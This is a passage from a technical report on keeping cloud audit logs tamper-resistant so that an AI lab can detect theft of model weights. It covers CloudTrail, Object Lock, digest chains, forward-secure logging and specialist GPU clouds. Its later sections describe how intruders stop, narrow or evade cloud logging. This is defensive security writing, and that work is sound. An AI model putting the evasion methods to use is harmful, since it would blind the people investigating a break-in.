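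According to a post on Microsoft's community site, Azure Policy works mainly for new resources, cannot easily update existing settings and may create duplicates. *Configure Diagnostic Settings for Storage Accounts to Sentinel at Scale*, a post on a personal blog, found that the built-in policy for storage accounts turned on only transaction metrics for the account as a whole. This matters for weights because metrics can show that reads increased, but not who read which checkpoint. A lab would need a custom policy to collect records of individual reads.

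### Cluster, host and network logs

An organization trail collects only what CloudTrail records. Other AWS services produce network flow logs, which list connections between machines, and DNS logs, which list the domain names that machines look up. AWS's design also stores both in the log archive account, but the lab has to set them up separately. A training administrator may be able to turn them off unless a deny rule prevents it.

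Training clusters often run on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. Requests to the cluster go through its API server. KubeDojo's *Module 6.1*, a tutorial on Kubernetes auditing, explains that this server creates the audit records, following a policy that sets how much detail to keep. It then writes them to a local file or sends them to another system. If the lab runs the API server and keeps only the local file, an intruder who takes over the server can delete the records. The lab can limit this loss by immediately sending each record to another system.

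A program on each training machine usually forwards its logs to the archive, and an intruder with full control of the machine can stop the program or feed it false entries. The archive protects entries that arrived before that point, but it can't make later ones trustworthy.

### Specialist GPU clouds

Many labs also rent from companies that specialize in AI chips. When Anthropic signed a deal with a new provider called Volta in August 2026, it was already buying from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Within a month, it also signed a six-year deal with Lambda (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*). A model's weights have to be present wherever it trains or runs, but an AWS organization trail doesn't record activity on another company's cloud.

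The specialist providers' logs vary widely. The table compares three of them, using documentation from CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe's *Audit Logs*.

| Provider | Are reads of stored files in the audit log? | How can the lab get the logs out? |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Yes, if the lab requests access and turns logging on; limited availability | Storage logs go to a bucket in the lab's own CoreWeave organization; console, API and Kubernetes audit logs can go straight to Amazon S3 or a web address |
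| Nebius | Off by default; the lab turns them on for each bucket after contacting support; in preview | One-time exports of a chosen period to a bucket in the same region |
| Crusoe | No | Queries to an API that covers the past 90 days |

CoreWeave comes closest to the AWS arrangement. Its forwarding service, Telemetry Relay, can deliver several kinds of audit log directly to a bucket in the lab's archive. Customers can't forward storage logs, which record checkpoint reads, without help from support. These logs stay in a bucket that the lab manages, so the lab should copy them to the archive promptly. CoreWeave bundles the records at least every 15 minutes and does not keep them in strict order. An organization-wide setting for read logging covers only buckets created after the lab turns it on, so existing checkpoint buckets need their own setting. CoreWeave also deletes logs in its monitoring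 system when their retention period ends, and recommends forwarding audit logs that customers need for longer.

A busy training run on Nebius could cause some file reads to go unlogged. Nebius' *Quotas in Audit Logs* sets a default limit of 1,000 events per second in each region for actions on stored files, and Nebius drops any excess. If 500 machines each open ten checkpoint files in the same second, they produce 5,000 events, and Nebius would drop about 4,000 of them. The dropped events might well include a thief's read. A lab should ask for a higher limit before relying on these logs, and monitor how close its event rate comes to that limit.

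Exports from Nebius include only management operations unless the customer asks for actions on stored files, so a lab could archive every export for a year without capturing any file reads. The lab also has to schedule the exports itself, since each covers a fixed period. It could instead use Datadog, a monitoring company whose Nebius integration collects account-level audit events and Kubernetes audit logs, but Datadog would then have a copy of the records.

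Crusoe's log covers actions such as starting a machine or changing someone's role, but not logins to the machines themselves. Only admins can see the log, so the program that copies it to the archive needs an admin's credentials. If that program runs in the archive, anyone who breaks into the archive might be able to take over the lab's Crusoe account. It would be safer to run the program elsewhere and let it add files to the archive but not read or change them. Lambda has the opposite problem, because ordinary team members can also access its audit logs, according to Lambda's *Access and security*.

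Some other providers make archiving easier. Vultr's *How to Export Data from Audit Logs Object Storage* describes a subscription that continuously writes account events to a dedicated bucket. Oracle's cloud keeps audit logs for 365 days, and its *Audit Log Retention Period* says customers cannot change the period. An intruder with a customer's login therefore can't shorten it, but a lab that wants a longer record has to keep its own copy.

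At the specialist clouds, the lab's own administrators generally control log forwarding or exports, so an intruder with their access could stop the records. The archive should raise an alarm when any provider's records stop arriving. OpenAI lacked this kind of check when it lost audit records. The lab also needs a list that matches identities across providers, because the same engineer might appear as a role session in CloudTrail and as an email address in Crusoe's log. Without the list, an investigator could mistake one person's activity for two people's.

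## What stops someone from altering or deleting the archived logs?

An intruder in the training account can't reach the archive, but someone who steals an archive administrator's login can. In AWS, S3 Object Lock makes logs tamper-resistant by blocking attempts to delete or overwrite the stored files. CloudTrail's log file integrity validation makes them tamper-evident by showing afterwards whether anyone has changed them. A lab needs both tools, although AWS presents them as two options.

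Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) points out that cryptography can only detect the deletion of log entries. Preventing it requires write-once media, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

Write-once storage has a different weakness. Object Lock protects one version of a file but still lets people upload a new version under the same name. If an intruder uploads an edited version of the file that holds the 03:14 record, the original survives, but anyone who opens the file by name gets the forgery. The investigator then needs CloudTrail's hash to tell which version AWS delivered.

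### Object Lock on AWS

Write-once storage prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes that differ in who can lift the lock early.

In governance mode, most users can't delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, but anyone with a special bypass permission can if their request includes an explicit instruction to bypass the lock. Amazon's web console adds this instruction by default, so the lock offers little protection against a careless click by an administrator who has the permission.

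In compliance mode, nobody can delete or overwrite the file until its retention period ends, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the period either, although users with the right permission can extend it.

A legal hold locks a file indefinitely, whether or not the file also has a retention period. It is useful if an investigation starts shortly before the logs are due to expire. But anyone with permission to place a hold can also remove it, so a lab that suspects its own archive administrators should extend the compliance period instead.

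Compliance mode is the better choice for a log archive, once the lab has tested its settings in governance mode. Its main drawback is that the lab can't delete a log before the lock expires, even if the log accidentally includes a password or personal data. An intruder could also lock files for decades to run up the storage bill, so the lab should set a maximum lock period in the bucket policy.

A lab can set a default retention period for a whole S3 bucket. S3 sets each file's lock expiry date when the file arrives, so a new default doesn't lock logs already in the bucket, and the lab has to lock those separately.

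An ordinary delete request can also appear to succeed on a locked file. S3 returns a success code and adds a delete marker, which hides the file from anyone who tries to open it by name. The locked version remains, and a request to delete that specific version fails. An investigator can find it by listing all versions.

### The Azure and Google Cloud counterparts

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
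|---|---|---|---|
| Retention that an administrator can remove | Governance mode, with the bypass permission | Unlocked policy | Unlocked retention policy |
| Retention that no customer can shorten | Compliance mode | Locked policy | Locked retention policy |
| Protection with no end date | Legal hold | Legal hold | Object hold |

On Azure, the lab has to lock the immutability policy. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* warns that unlocked policies don't provide delete protection. Once the policy is locked, Azure also blocks deletion of the storage account that contains the logs.

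Azure can also protect a log file that is still growing. An optional setting lets a program add new blocks to the end of a file but not change or delete the existing ones. The retention period then runs from the last addition, so if a program writes to a file for ten days under a 90-day policy, the file stays locked until 100 days after its creation.

Google Cloud applies a retention policy to files already in the bucket as well as new ones, unlike a new default on AWS, which doesn't cover existing files. According to Google Cloud, customers can set a retention period of up to 100 years, and locking the policy is irreversible. Some descriptive data attached to a file can still be edited, so investigators can't rely on it as protected evidence.

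### What can still destroy locked logs

On AWS, the only way to delete a file in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to delete the account that holds it. An intruder who controls the management account can do this without breaking into the log archive account. AWS's *Close an account created in Account Factory* explains that the management account can close member accounts without signing in to them as root. AWS limits closures to 10% of member accounts in any 30 days, but that doesn't stop an intruder who only wants to close one.

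If the account that holds the logs is closed, the lab has 90 days to ask AWS Support to reopen it. After that, AWS closes it permanently and deletes whatever remains in it. However, AWS's CloudTrail documentation describes the bucket as deleted when the account closes, so a lab shouldn't count on having the full 90 days. It should strictly limit access to the management account, set an alarm for any account closure, and keep a copy of the logs in an account outside the organization.

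Destroying the encryption key is almost as effective as deleting the logs, because nobody could read the locked files. Google Cloud won't let customers destroy a key version while it protects files in a locked bucket that haven't reached their release date. AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, and customers can cancel during that time. Object Lock protects the files but not the key, so the lab needs an alarm for scheduled key deletions that reaches people who can cancel them. The lab could also encrypt the second copy with a different key.

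Several smaller gaps can also cost the lab its logs:

| Gap | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| An administrator uses the bypass permission in governance mode | Use compliance mode |
| Someone shortens the bucket's default period, so new files get a brief lock | Deny the change to everyday administrators and set an alarm for it |
| The retention period ends during an investigation | Extend it as soon as the investigation starts |
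| Someone deletes the Google Cloud project that holds the bucket | Google blocks this with a lien, but a project owner can remove it; have few owners and set an alarm for lien removal |

### CloudTrail's signed digest files

Every hour, CloudTrail writes a digest file that lists the log files it delivered in the previous hour, with a hash of each one. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key, and customers can check the signature with the matching public key. CloudTrail stores the digests in the same bucket as the logs, in a separate folder.

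According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, CloudTrail signs four items together for each digest of hashes: the end of the period it covers, its storage location, the hash of its contents, and the signature of the previous digest. Including the previous signature links the digests into a chain.

If an intruder edits the log file that contains the 03:14 record, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If they edit the digest too, its signature is no longer valid. If they delete the digest, the next one still contains a reference to it. To hide the change completely, the intruder would need the private key to sign new versions of that digest and every later one.

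CloudTrail creates the digests but doesn't check them, so the lab has to run AWS's validate-logs command or write its own tool. The command starts with the most recent digest in the chosen period and works backwards. For an organization trail, each run covers one account in one Region, so a lab with 20 accounts active in 10 Regions would need 200 runs. The lab should schedule these runs, because an investigator who first validates the logs months after a theft may find that missing files can no longer be recovered.

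The results show which file was changed but not which record. One damaged file doesn't stop the command from validating the others. In a sample output from AWS (2026), one of 23 digests fails its signature check and the other 22 are valid.

The command checks only log files listed in a digest, so it raises no error if an intruder adds a forged file under a new name. Investigators can have the command list every file it validated, and treat any log file missing from that list as suspect.

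CloudTrail writes a digest every hour, even when there was no activity. A missing digest therefore needs an explanation, although the cause may be harmless. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* notes that a faulty bucket policy or a service disruption can delay digests, and that the chain may look broken until CloudTrail redelivers them. Log files that miss their original digest because of processing delays appear in a separate "backfill" digest. According to AWS, backfill digests form their own chain, so a lab that writes its own validation tool has to check both chains.

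A lab can also break the chain by turning validation off. In Amazon's example, a customer turns it off from noon on January 2 until noon on January 10. CloudTrail never creates digests for the log files it delivered in those eight days, so the customer can't later prove that they are unchanged. When validation resumes, the new chain starts with a digest that has no link to the old one, so an unexpected starting digest should trigger an alarm.

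### A worked example with four records

The simplest version of this idea is a hash chain, which links individual records:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ m(i))

Here m(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash h(i) depends on the new record and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier record.

In a toy example, each record is a two-digit number, and the hash function H appends the record to the previous hash and takes the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 00. If the first record is 12, the first hash is the remainder of 0012, which is 12. If the second record is 45, the second hash is the remainder of 1245, which is 81.

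Suppose the four records are:

1. Someone assumes TrainingRole (12).
2. The session lists the checkpoint files (45).
3. The session reads a checkpoint (30).
4. Another job saves a new checkpoint (81).

The table shows the original hashes and what a checker would calculate after each of two kinds of tampering.

| Record | Original hash | Record 2 altered from 45 to 47 | Record 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
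| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| 3 | 79 | 85 | (gone) |
| 4 | 27 | 45 | 33 |

A checker who knows that the last hash should be 27 detects both changes. If the intruder alters record 2 and removes record 3, the last hash becomes 39, which also differs from 27.

The checker must get the 27 from somewhere the intruder can't change. The formula is public, so an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash after the altered record and store the new values. CloudTrail's signature prevents this, because the intruder can't sign the new final hash. The toy function also has only 97 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false record that gives the right one. CloudTrail uses SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

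### What a valid chain can't show

If someone removes record 4 from the example, the remaining hashes, 12, 81 and 79, are all still correct. To detect the deletion, a checker needs to know from another source that the log had a fourth record. This is called a truncation attack, and it works on the end of any chain.

The newest CloudTrail digest is exposed in the same way, because no later digest refers to it yet. If someone deleted it along with its log files, the rest of the chain would look complete until the next digest arrived, and if logging had stopped, there might not be one. AWS sends a final digest when a customer stops logging, but someone who could delete files could delete that too. Object Lock in compliance mode closes most of this gap, provided the bucket's default retention period covers the digests. An alarm for any hour without a digest would catch many of the remaining cases.

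Validation also can't reveal events that CloudTrail never recorded, such as checkpoint reads while data events were off.

A valid signature shows that a log file hasn't changed since CloudTrail delivered it, but not that its records are true. Similarly, write-once storage will preserve any false entries that an intruder sends from a training machine.

### Protecting logs on a machine that an intruder takes over

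A training machine has to write its own log of what programs did on it, so an intruder who takes over the machine may find both the log and the key that protects it. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by erasing each key after use. It provides a property called forward integrity, which cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first defined in 1997.

In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine shares a starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to calculate a short tag for the first record, then hashes the key to get the next key and permanently erases the old one. Hashing can't be reversed, so nobody can calculate an old key from a newer one.

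If an intruder takes over after the third record, they find key 4. They can calculate later keys from it, but not keys 1 to 3, so they can't forge new versions of the first three records. They can still delete those records, but when the trusted computer next receives the log, it can recalculate every tag from the starting key it kept and detect that records are missing. The design also requires a special closing record, so an intruder can't cut a log short and make it look properly finished.

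Schneier and Kelsey's method does not protect records made after an attacker takes over the machine. They also acknowledge that it is unnecessary if the machine has a reliable, fast connection to the trusted computer and can send each record immediately. Most training machines in a data centre have such a connection, so a lab should rely mainly on immediate forwarding. Forward-secure tags are still useful for records waiting in a queue, which may be the ones that describe the break-in.

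Checking entries is also slow with the first method. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that verifying one entry means recalculating every key up to it.

Speed has been a more serious problem when writing the log. Attackers can gain full control of a machine very soon after the first suspicious action, so the machine has to protect each record immediately. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that does this inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Nitro uses eBPF, a technology for running small, pre-checked programs in the kernel without rebuilding it. Each processor core protects its own records with its own key, so cores don't have to wait for one another.

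Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on realistic workloads. It lost almost no records, while other systems lost between 31% and 98% under the same conditions. The loss rates matter more to an investigator, because a cryptographic tag can show that a surviving record is genuine but can't recover one that an overloaded system dropped. The tests used a machine with 36 logical cores, so a lab would have to find out how Nitro performs when a large cluster loads a checkpoint.

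Zhao and colleagues also found a truncation attack on an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stores its tags unencrypted beside the records. An intruder could delete recent records and put back an older tag that matched the shorter log. Nitro encrypts the tags it stores, so the intruder can't reuse them.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain makes it inconvenient for an outsider to check one record in a very long log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a history tree, based on an older structure called a Merkle tree.

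For four records, the log's operator hashes each record, then hashes the results for records 1 and 2 together, and does the same for records 3 and 4. Hashing those two new hashes together gives a single root hash. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains that changing any record changes the hashes above it, up to the root.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The checker can rebuild the root from these and compare it with a root obtained earlier. The proof needs two hashes because the tree has two levels above the record hashes. Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold but adds one hash to the proof. For a million records, the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

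Crosby and Wallach's system needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million, while a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The system handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware produced the signatures.

A history tree can also show that today's log contains all of yesterday's. An auditor who kept yesterday's root asks for a few hashes and uses them to rebuild both the old root and the new one. If the operator has rolled back the log and rewritten it, the old root won't match. Crosby and Wallach emphasize that this works only if auditors run the check. An operator who knows that nobody will check a record can change it undetected.

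CloudTrail uses a chain of signed digests instead of a tree. This is adequate for a lab checking its own logs, because each digest has its own signature and the lab can check a single hour. A tree over individual records would be more useful for proving something to a regulator or court, because the lab could disclose one record and a few hashes and keep the rest private. With CloudTrail, it would have to hand over the whole log file containing that record.

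### How far does the lab have to trust the provider?

AWS records the event, hashes the file, signs the digest and supplies the public key for checking the signature. It also runs the storage that enforces the lock. Someone inside AWS with enough access might be able to leave out a record before hashing, or sign a false digest that passes every check. An outsider with a stolen signing key could also sign a false digest. Such a theft is plausible, since the Storm-0558 hackers obtained a signing key from Microsoft, which never found out how.

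*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, points out that CloudTrail's design fails when AWS is a party to a dispute. If a lab accused an Amazon employee of copying its model weights, for example, the main evidence would come from Amazon.

Better protection for the logs would help against a single dishonest employee, an intruder in the logging system, or a provider that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure. It wouldn't help much against a provider determined to steal a lab's weights. A lab that trains on Amazon's machines usually already trusts Amazon with the weights, and a provider might be able to copy them from its own hardware without making any request that CloudTrail records.

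**A copy with a second provider** protects against a closed account, a destroyed key and later changes by the first provider. It doesn't correct records that were already false when they were copied. The program that copies the logs should be able to add files but not delete them, or an intruder who controls it could erase both copies. Amazon's command can't validate files that have moved, so the lab needs its own tool to check the copy. The lab should also save the public keys and the signature of the newest digest, which is stored in S3's metadata and not in the digest file. A second copy means the lab must pay for more storage, and it gives thieves another place to steal the logs from.

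The lab could send a hash of each digest to an outside auditor, a timestamping service or a public log as soon as the digest arrives. For one account in one Region, that is one hash an hour, or 8,760 a year, which takes up about 280 kilobytes. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the contents, but if AWS or the lab later changed the history, the hashes would no longer match. This protects a regulator even if the lab wants to hide something, which a copy under the lab's control would not.

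*Agent Flight Recorder* proposes anchoring records on a blockchain, which avoids relying on one designated authority. A lab could probably get most of the benefit more simply by sending the hashes to several independent organizations. The organizations would need to compare the hashes they received, because an operator could send them different versions. Nobody can restore a deleted log from its hash, so the lab would still need the second copy.

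Requiring two people to approve deletions is a good safeguard against one corrupt or compromised administrator. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, includes this as an optional enhancement to control AU-9, which requires organizations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion. Under the enhancement, two authorized people must approve the deletion or movement of audit records, and NIST suggests rotating these people to make collusion less likely. S3 offers a related feature, MFA Delete, which requires a code from a second device, but one person could hold both the login and the device. Neither measure prevents the cloud provider itself from altering or deleting the logs.

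The text of AU-9 on Open Security Architecture lists other enhancements, some of which a standard cloud archive might not meet. For high-impact systems, NIST calls for cryptographic protection, which the digests provide, and for storage on a physically different system from the one being audited. A separate AWS account separates permissions but not necessarily physical systems, and logs of reads from S3 are themselves archived in S3. Using a second provider would meet the requirement more convincingly. NIST also lists hardware-enforced write-once media as an optional enhancement. Object Lock probably doesn't qualify, because Amazon's software enforces it.

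None of these remedies would reveal a read that AWS left out of the log. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the program that submits an event can immediately demand proof that the log contains it. A lab on AWS can run a cruder check by having its jobs keep their own list of the checkpoint files they read, then confirming that each read appears in CloudTrail. Any missing read shows that the log is unreliable. If every read appears, the lab has good evidence that CloudTrail records ordinary reads, but the check can't detect the omission of a thief's read, because that read would not be on the lab's list.

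## How do intruders switch off or avoid cloud logging?

An intruder who can't delete records from the archive can still try to stop new ones from reaching it. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, covers this in *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), numbered T1685.002. This entry replaced T1562.008 in April 2026, when MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split the category "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". Tampering with cloud logs now comes under Defense Impairment. The matching entry in Amazon's catalogue, AWS's *Impair Defenses*, still uses the old number, so a lab that searches its alerts by number should look for both.

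Amazon's catalogue includes only techniques that the AWS incident response team has seen intruders use against customers. Its entry on CloudTrail is therefore good evidence that intruders tamper with the service, although it gives no figures for how often.

The table sorts the techniques by what the intruder does to the log.

| Type | Permission the intruder needs | Trace | Prevention | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
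| Stopping a trail | Stop or delete trails; for an organization trail, in the management account or a delegated one | StopLogging or DeleteTrail event | Organization trail; deny rule for ordinary trails | Either event; no new log files |
| Narrowing a trail | Edit trails; for an organization trail, in the management account or a delegated one | UpdateTrail or PutEventSelectors event | Organization trail; deny rule for ordinary trails | Any change to the settings; a missing test event |
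| Breaking delivery or encryption | Change the archive bucket's policy or the encryption key | Policy or key change in the archive account; delivery errors on the trail | Bucket and key outside the training account | No new log files or digests |
| Removing an account from the organization | Leave the organization | LeaveOrganization and AcceptHandshake events | Deny rule | Any attempt, including a failed one |
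| Downgrading a user's audit | Manage licences or mailbox auditing | Licence change or audit exemption | Few administrators with this power | A mailbox whose records suddenly stop |
| Acting outside the log's coverage | Access to the resource, but no power over logging | None in the audit log | Data events on; every Region covered | None from the audit log; host or network logs may help |

### Stopping a trail

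When someone stops or deletes a trail, CloudTrail no longer delivers records to the trail's bucket or to CloudWatch Logs. According to AWS, the 90-day Event history still continues, and the request to stop the trail appears there as a management event, so an intruder can't easily hide that they switched off the log.

Event history contains no data events. Suppose an intruder stops the only trail covering a training account at 03:02, downloads a checkpoint at 03:14 and restarts the trail at 04:10. An investigator can find the stop, the restart and any change to permissions in between. But there is no record of the download, so the lab would have to assume that the intruder copied every checkpoint their credentials could open.

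An organization trail largely prevents intruders in the training account from switching off logging, because administrators there can't stop it. Ordinary trails need a deny rule. Tamnoon's *CloudTrail Protection*, a template from a security vendor, blocks attempts to stop, delete or update a trail. It suggests testing the rule by confirming that those attempts fail and that creating a new trail still works. Deny rules limit only member accounts, so they don't protect the trail from an intruder in the management account. A reorganization can also weaken the protection by accident, because AWS turns an organization trail into an ordinary one if the account that created it stops being the management account.

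AWS also suggests a rule that automatically turns the trail back on. This shortens the gap in the logs but doesn't prevent it, and the intruder may stop the trail again. The rule should alert someone each time it runs, or the lab may never learn about the gap.

GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, raises an alert when someone disables a CloudTrail trail. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists the alert's default severity as Low, below the Medium for disabling logs in Bedrock, a service for running AI models. A security team that reads only medium and high alerts would miss the CloudTrail one. A second alert, rated Medium, covers stop and delete requests that look unusual for the user who made them, so it might catch the same action. A lab shouldn't rely on that, and should treat any unplanned change to a trail as urgent.

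An alarm's reliability also depends on how it gets its data. GuardDuty reads its own copy of management events, and AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* confirms that changes to a customer's CloudTrail settings don't affect that copy. Many customers instead build alarms with EventBridge, a service that reacts to events as they happen. EventBridge receives CloudTrail records only if a trail is active, so an intruder who stops the lab's only trail may also silence those alarms. EventBridge rules also ignore read-only management events by default, so they would miss most reconnaissance.

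Intruders also target GuardDuty, and the AWS catalogue lists disabling or modifying it as a separate technique. If the lab runs GuardDuty from a central security account, an alert that one account's detector has stopped reporting is as important as an alert about that account's trail.

Tampering with logging leaves similar traces in other clouds. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Disable or Modify Cloud Logs* (2025) recommends watching Google Cloud for sink changes that could redirect logs, and Azure for policy changes that remove logging from important accounts. It also advises listing the roles that may legitimately change logging. A lab can then raise an alarm as soon as any other role tries.

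### Narrowing what a trail records

Narrowing what a trail records is harder to notice than stopping it, because its status still shows that logging is on and log files still arrive. An intruder with permission to edit the trail could exclude read events, or data events for a single bucket. Splunk's detection rule *ASL AWS Defense Evasion Update Cloudtrail* checks for another such change, in which a trail that covered every Region is set to cover only one.

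For a lab, the worst change would be to stop logging data events for the checkpoint bucket. Investigators would still receive thousands of records about machines, permissions and other buckets, and might not notice that the checkpoint records were missing. The change produces a PutEventSelectors or UpdateTrail event. Legitimate changes to a production trail should be rare, so an alert on every such event is unlikely to produce many false alarms.

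The lab should watch its secondary logs the same way. S3's server access logs might contain a read that the trail missed, so an intruder has a reason to disable them too. Elastic's *AWS S3 Bucket Server Access Logging Disabled* (2024) raises a medium-severity alert when someone disables these logs, but warns that administrators sometimes do so for ordinary reasons.

Other changes leave the records intact but make them less useful. MITRE mentions removing a trail's notifications and turning off log validation or encryption. Without notifications, a monitoring tool that waits for them might never open the new log files, and the alarms that depend on that tool would then not work.

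### Breaking delivery or encryption

An intruder can stop log delivery while the trail stays on by changing the archive bucket's policy or disabling the encryption key. AWS warns that disabling or deleting a key also stops delivery to an event data store, which holds the searchable copy of the logs.

An intruder in the training account can't disable the encryption key or schedule its deletion if the bucket and key belong to the log archive account. An archive administrator could, and an engineer clearing out old keys might do so by mistake. AWS logs both actions as management events of the write type, and encryption and decryption as reads. A lab that wants to spend less on key records can therefore stop logging the reads and keep the few write events, which would show that a key was being disabled or deleted, but it would lose the evidence of who decrypted its logs.

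CloudTrail reports delivery errors on the trail's status page, but AWS's *Troubleshooting issues with an organization trail* notes that requests that time out don't appear there. SentinelOne's *Amazon CloudTrail trail logs should be delivered to a destination S3 bucket* recommends checking when the last log file arrived. This is the better test because it works whatever the cause of the failure.

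Databricks, a data analytics company, lets customers send audit logs to their own storage. Sood (2025), in *Log delivery configuration is silently disabled without alerts*, explains that repeated failures on the customer's side over 14 days can switch off delivery without any notification. The usual cause is a permissions error. After fixing the permissions, someone also has to turn delivery back on. An intruder could cause the same failure by changing the storage bucket's permissions and waiting two weeks, and it would look like a maintenance mistake.

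### Removing an account from the organization

On May 19, 2026, Amazon's incident response team warned about intruders who remove a compromised account from its organization (AWS News, *CIRT insights*, 2026). *CIRT insights* describes this as a new approach that the team was seeing in customers' accounts, but doesn't name the victims or give their number. The technique isn't entirely new, as Amazon's catalogue has had an entry for it since September 2024.

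Besides losing the organization trail, the account stops sending its GuardDuty findings to the central security team, and the deny rules that restricted it no longer apply. The organization's billing alerts no longer cover it either, so expensive activity could go unnoticed. The account still contains the company's resources, which for a lab might include checkpoints. It may keep its own CloudTrail history, but the intruder would control the account that holds it.

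Amazon's two descriptions differ on what access an intruder needs. The older catalogue entry, AWS's *Modify Cloud Resource Hierarchy*, assumes access to the management account. The 2026 warning describes a request to leave the organization, made from the member account by any user or role with permission to do so. The warning draws on recent cases, so a lab should plan for an intruder who has broken into only the training account.

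A rule that denies member accounts permission to leave the organization prevents this, and AWS considers it the most effective control for the least effort. AWS automatically applies a rule that stops member accounts from leaving or closing themselves, but only in organizations created through the web console since July 10, 2026. Labs that have older organizations or create new ones with scripts have to add the rule themselves. The management account can still remove a member.

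An account that leaves the organization generates at least two log events, which may be the last the archive receives from it. Elastic's *AWS Attempt to Leave Organization* raises an alert on any attempt to leave, even one that a deny rule blocks. An alert about a blocked attempt is especially valuable because the lab learns of the break-in while it still controls the account and receives its records.

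Intruders also reach management accounts. Datadog investigated a case in which someone used a leaked access key from a management account to send requests from five network addresses within 150 minutes. The intruder switched off the organization's integration with six AWS services, not including CloudTrail. Datadog couldn't work out why, because the change affected only accounts that might join later. One theory is that the intruder planned to add an account that would escape some security controls. But the intruder disabled the services in the order the web console lists them, which suggests someone working down the page more than following a careful plan. The same level of access might have been enough to delete an organization trail, which is a good reason not to keep long-lived keys in a management account.

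### Downgrading a user's audit

The clearest documented case of an intruder switching off an audit log involves email. In August 2022, the security company Mandiant reported that APT29, a Russia-linked espionage group also known as Cozy Bear, was targeting Microsoft 365 customers in NATO countries and had disabled Purview Audit on the accounts it was interested in (Paganini, 2022, *Russia-linked Cozy Bear uses evasive techniques to target Microsoft 365 users*). Purview Audit was then the premium feature that produced MailItemsAccessed, the record that exposed Storm-0558 a year later.

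Computer Weekly reported Mandiant as saying that once APT29 had disabled the audit, victims had no log to show which accounts the group had taken email from, or when. MITRE's entry says that APT29 disabled the audit "prior to stealing emails", but Mandiant called email collection only the most likely next step. Mandiant probably couldn't have been certain, because the group had switched off the log that would have shown whether it took email.

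To do this, an intruder needs an administrator's power over licences or mailbox settings. MITRE lists two other methods that need similar access, which are exempting a user's mailbox from auditing and moving the user from an E5 licence to the cheaper E3. The licence change hides less than it did in 2022 because Microsoft now gives E3 customers MailItemsAccessed events too, but exempting a mailbox probably works as well as before.

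Switching off logging for a few people attracts less attention than switching it off for everyone. The total number of records hardly changes, so an alarm based on that total may not go off. MITRE recommends watching for a sudden absence of records from particular mailboxes. IT World Canada's *Russian-based threat group targets Microsoft 365, says Mandiant* reports that Mandiant added a check to its investigation tool that lists every user whose advanced auditing is off. Running such a check daily would show that a user's logging was off even if the lab had missed the event that switched it off.

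A technique aimed at email matters to a lab because staff mailboxes may contain credentials and the locations of checkpoints. It also matters because Google Cloud's exemptions from Data Access logs create much the same risk for reads of stored files.

### Acting outside the log's coverage

An intruder who finds a gap in the logs doesn't need to tamper with them. Exploiting a gap requires no permission over logging and triggers none of the alarms for changed settings. The simplest example is downloading a checkpoint from a bucket where data event logging is off. Amazon's catalogue also lists using Regions where the customer doesn't normally work, which a trail covering only one Region would miss. A lab can block the Regions it doesn't need with a deny rule, but its trail should still cover every Region.

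Some logging gaps are the provider's fault. Researchers have found interfaces that left no record, and providers have fixed them. One was in IAM, the AWS service that manages users and permissions. iTnews' *AWS had a dangerous undocumented API* reported that researchers at Datadog told AWS about it in March 2022, and AWS fixed it in October 2022. For at least those seven months, an intruder who already had some access to an account could have looked up details such as its users and group policies without leaving a record in CloudTrail. GuardDuty couldn't have raised an alarm, because it relies on CloudTrail data.

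The interface was useful mainly for reconnaissance, and nothing in the report suggests that it exposed stored files such as model weights. iTnews doesn't mention any intruder using it, but this is weak evidence that none did, because a customer searching CloudTrail would have found nothing even if one had. Amazon's catalogue excludes techniques known only from researchers, so a lab that plans only from it would overlook gaps like this one.

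A customer can't fix a gap in the provider's logging, or even know that it exists. The customer can limit the damage by giving each role few permissions, because the interface was useful only to someone with stolen access. The customer can also keep records outside CloudTrail. Logs from the training machines and the network might show an unfamiliar program or a large transfer to an unknown address.

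### Erasing the past and silencing the future

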